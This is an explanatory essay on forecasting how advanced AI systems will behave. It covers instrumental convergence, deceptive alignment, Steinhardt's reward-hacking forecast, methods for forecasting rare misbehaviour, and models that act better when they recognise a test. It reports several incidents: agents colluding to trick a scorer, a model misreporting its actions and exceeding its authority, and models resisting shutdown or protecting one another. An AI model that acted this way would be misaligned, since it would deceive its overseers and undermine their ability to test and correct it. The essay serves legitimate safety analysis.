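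The proof covers less than it seems to. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence will say that two plus two is four. A person with a copy of the system could also find out its decisions by running it, without being a genius. And the proof concerns a system smarter than all people, whereas an AGI, as defined above, may only match them.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grid systems like the Game of Life. They found simplified rules that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems without tracking the small details, even where those details could only be worked out by running the system step by step.

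It is possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player can only guess that each man will make the move that looks best to her, so she would guess the same move for both. Yet she can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict where they will end up, though he may not know the route.

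Arbital's online reference article *Vingean uncertainty* compares the chess program Deep Blue with a program that picks its moves at random. Suppose a player facing Deep Blue estimates the probability of each move it might make, and the random program uses those probabilities to choose its moves. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect Deep Blue to play far better. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she has probably missed something and her chances of winning have fallen, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder.

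Knowing that an agent is highly capable makes an outcome more predictable only if the forecaster also knows the agent's goal. A chess grandmaster playing against her six-year-old daughter may want to lose, in which case someone who knew only how good she was would predict the wrong winner.

### When the goal is unknown

If instrumental convergence holds, forecasters can still predict some of an artificial general intelligence's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal, much as a passenger can predict that a driver will stop for fuel without knowing where he is going. But they can't use those predictions to determine whether the final goal is harmless or harmful.

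Yampolskiy concludes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. This is consistent with his proof, which concerns exact actions rather than general aims. But the conclusion is too strong, because the assumptions behind each of those goals can fail.

Forecasters could also look at the people who build the system. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggests listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each set of values would lead to a different future, so the list would narrow the possibilities. But this works only if developers can give a system the values they intend, which their training methods may not do.

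A third method is to infer the goal from what the system has done so far. But good behaviour in training may fit several goals that would lead the system to act differently later, as with the brother and sister who both washed their hands for praise.

### Three reference points

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, suggests forecasting future AI systems by comparing them with current systems, people and ideal optimisers. Ideal optimisers are imaginary agents that always take the best action for their goal. Each comparison tends to produce different errors. The table uses all three to consider whether an AGI would hoard.

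| Reference point | What it suggests about hoarding | Its typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems | Models differ, and some stop gathering energy once they have enough | It misses behaviour that first appears in later systems |
| People | Some would go on hoarding long after a shortage had ended | It assumes that an intelligent system will resemble a person |
| Ideal optimisers | It would keep whatever reserve its goal justified | It ignores how neural networks learn |

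Steinhardt considers current systems a good starting point for forecasting, but some abilities appeared only in larger models, and studying earlier systems would not have revealed them. Humans are another useful reference point because they can do things that AI systems cannot yet do. He listed using tools, learning a subject quickly and planning over months as abilities that future systems would probably gain. OpenAI has since released a model that operates desktop software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

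Comparison with people is more useful for predicting an artificial general intelligence's abilities than its drives. People can plan, so planning is possible, and developers have a strong reason to build it. But hunger comes from a particular brain circuit that developers have no reason to copy. Steinhardt is also wary of relying on the comparison because humans are a single example, and because intuitions about human behaviour already influence how we think about any intelligent agent.

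Thinking about ideal optimisers suggests predictions that the other two comparisons would not. For example, a system that optimises only for likely text would not avoid a common falsehood. But Steinhardt thinks that researchers who rely on this comparison tend to be too pessimistic, because they give too little weight to facts about real networks. A network may contain nothing that corresponds to a single, fixed goal.

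In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, Steinhardt applies the comparison to deceptive alignment, in which a system has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well during training so that they will not change that goal. He says he usually starts out sceptical of such thought experiments. He becomes less sceptical when he considers how often new behaviour has emerged, but some doubt remains because the scenarios fit poorly with how neural networks work.

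A forecast is more convincing if all three comparisons support it. But current language models learned from human writing, so a similarity between them and people is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

### The record of forecasts about behaviour

Few well-known forecasts about AI concern how it would tend to behave. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five, of which only Omohundro's paper on AI drives is mainly about behaviour. The other four are mainly about what machines could achieve, whether they could understand anything, or when new technology would arrive.

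Steinhardt (2023), in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, made a more specific forecast, giving a probability of more than 50% that deception and long-term planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models. He used two rules: an ability that would reduce a model's training loss will probably appear eventually, and complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models and their training data grow.

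Steinhardt defined deception as misleading a human supervisor because this earns at least as much reward as doing the task properly. The model need not intend to deceive. He expected deception to become more common as models learned more about their supervisors, had longer conversations and became able to act outside a chat. For instance, a model rewarded for citing outside evidence might set up a fake account, post an answer on a web forum and then cite it.

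He also thought that blatant deception might appear suddenly. Suppose a good honest answer scores 6 out of 7, a successful deception scores 6.5 and a deception that the supervisor catches scores 1. If the model has a probability p of getting away with it, deception pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6, so p > 0.91

If the share of the time a model could deceive successfully rose from 90% to 92%, its better strategy would change from honesty to deception. Steinhardt expected a smoother change in practice, because some questions offer better opportunities to deceive than others.

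The central forecast came true. Models have cheated on programming tasks in several studies, though often by exploiting automatic tests instead of fooling a person. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents in separate test environments had worked together for days to trick a scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The next month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had sometimes misreported its actions and exceeded its authority in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

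It is less clear whether Steinhardt was right about the threshold. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, but this is at most weak evidence that models start deceiving people before they are good at it. The threshold depends on what a model can get away with during training, and a separate test may catch deception that the training missed. Researchers also cannot count undetected deceptions. Steinhardt set no deadline and said only "more than 50%", so his success does not show whether 55% or 95% would have been the better estimate.

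Omohundro's forecast about the chess robot has a mixed record. Some models have resisted shutdown, as he expected the robot to do, but in several cases a clear instruction was enough to prevent this. He also expected the robot to break into other computers to copy itself. OpenAI's agents did break into another company's computers, but apparently not for that reason.

The more optimistic forecasts have a mixed record too. Pinker argued in 2019 that an intelligent system would understand what people meant by their instructions, and language models are good at this. But GPT-6.1 Astra still exceeded its instructions, though it presumably understood them at least as well as earlier models did.

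Neither Omohundro nor Steinhardt predicted that training a model to write insecure code could make it argue for wiping out humanity, or that models would neglect their own tasks to save another model from shutdown. Steinhardt came closer to predicting the first when he warned that a prompt could bring out a harmful persona. His example was Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, which tried to convince a user that the year was 2022 and accused the user of wasting its time. It is hard to prove that nobody else predicted these behaviours, because someone may have done so in a forgotten blog post.

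Both men had asked what would help a system reach a goal or earn a reward. A forecaster who had thought about how people treat their colleagues might have been more likely to predict that models would protect each other.

A newer model can also behave better than the one before it. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, is more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and admit its limitations, according to Help Net Security. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company planned to keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A forecast that assumes the next model will behave like the last one can therefore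 go wrong within a few months, even if both have the same base model.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Ordinary tests can miss rare failures, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a developer who runs 10,000 test queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but 100 million queries from users will produce about 100 cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how the riskiest queries in a small test can indicate how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. The method estimates each query's probability of producing bad behaviour, because recording only whether it did so can hide differences in risk. For example, two queries may both get safe answers even though one has a 1% chance of a dangerous answer and the other has almost none.

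Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = cn^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants, which they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for programming success, with the number of queries in place of computing power.

Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 0.1% chance, so −log Q has fallen by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the forecast is as follows.

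| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

A dangerous behaviour can be likely to appear across many queries even if each query is very unlikely to produce it. If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

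Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

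They also forecast whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy its parameters elsewhere, which are closer to the tendencies at issue here. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about these behaviors. One question was whether to make a change that would temporarily shut the model down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. When no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points.

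Forecasting how many prompts would lead to a bad choice was harder. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. An estimate within a factor of 11 can still help a developer tell whether to expect ten cases or ten thousand.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do during a real task. They also checked forecasts only for sets of queries up to about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas companies answer billions of queries a day. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance, and a developer who had never thought of models protecting each other would have had no reason to measure it.

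### Models that recognise tests

The method also assumes that the test queries are typical of real use. This may not hold if people find new uses for a model or change their attacks when the first ones fail, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested, and otherwise misbehaves once in 1,000 queries. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 1 in 10,000 test queries. If it also mistakes 10% of real queries for tests, it will misbehave in 9 in 10,000 real queries, nine times the rate measured in testing. With more tests, the developer would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

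Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record in the blackmail test and OLMo-3-7B's better behaviour when it thought someone was watching suggest that this problem is real. A model could produce either result without plotting against its developers. If it often met tests in training where bad behaviour lowered its score, it could learn to behave better when tested, much as many drivers slow down near a speed camera out of habit.

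A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it otherwise would, if it plays the villain in a scenario that reads like a thriller. A high rate of bad behaviour in an artificial test may therefore overstate how often the model would behave badly in real use.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release. They also propose measuring the riskiest queries during use to estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk becomes too high. This works best for behaviour common enough to leave some trace in ordinary use.

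Behaviour that depends on a rare opportunity is harder to forecast. A developer who wants to know whether an agent would seize control of a company's computers cannot safely give it a real chance to do so. The agent will first meet that opportunity either in an artificial test, which it may recognise as a test, or in real use, where a mistake could be hard to undo.
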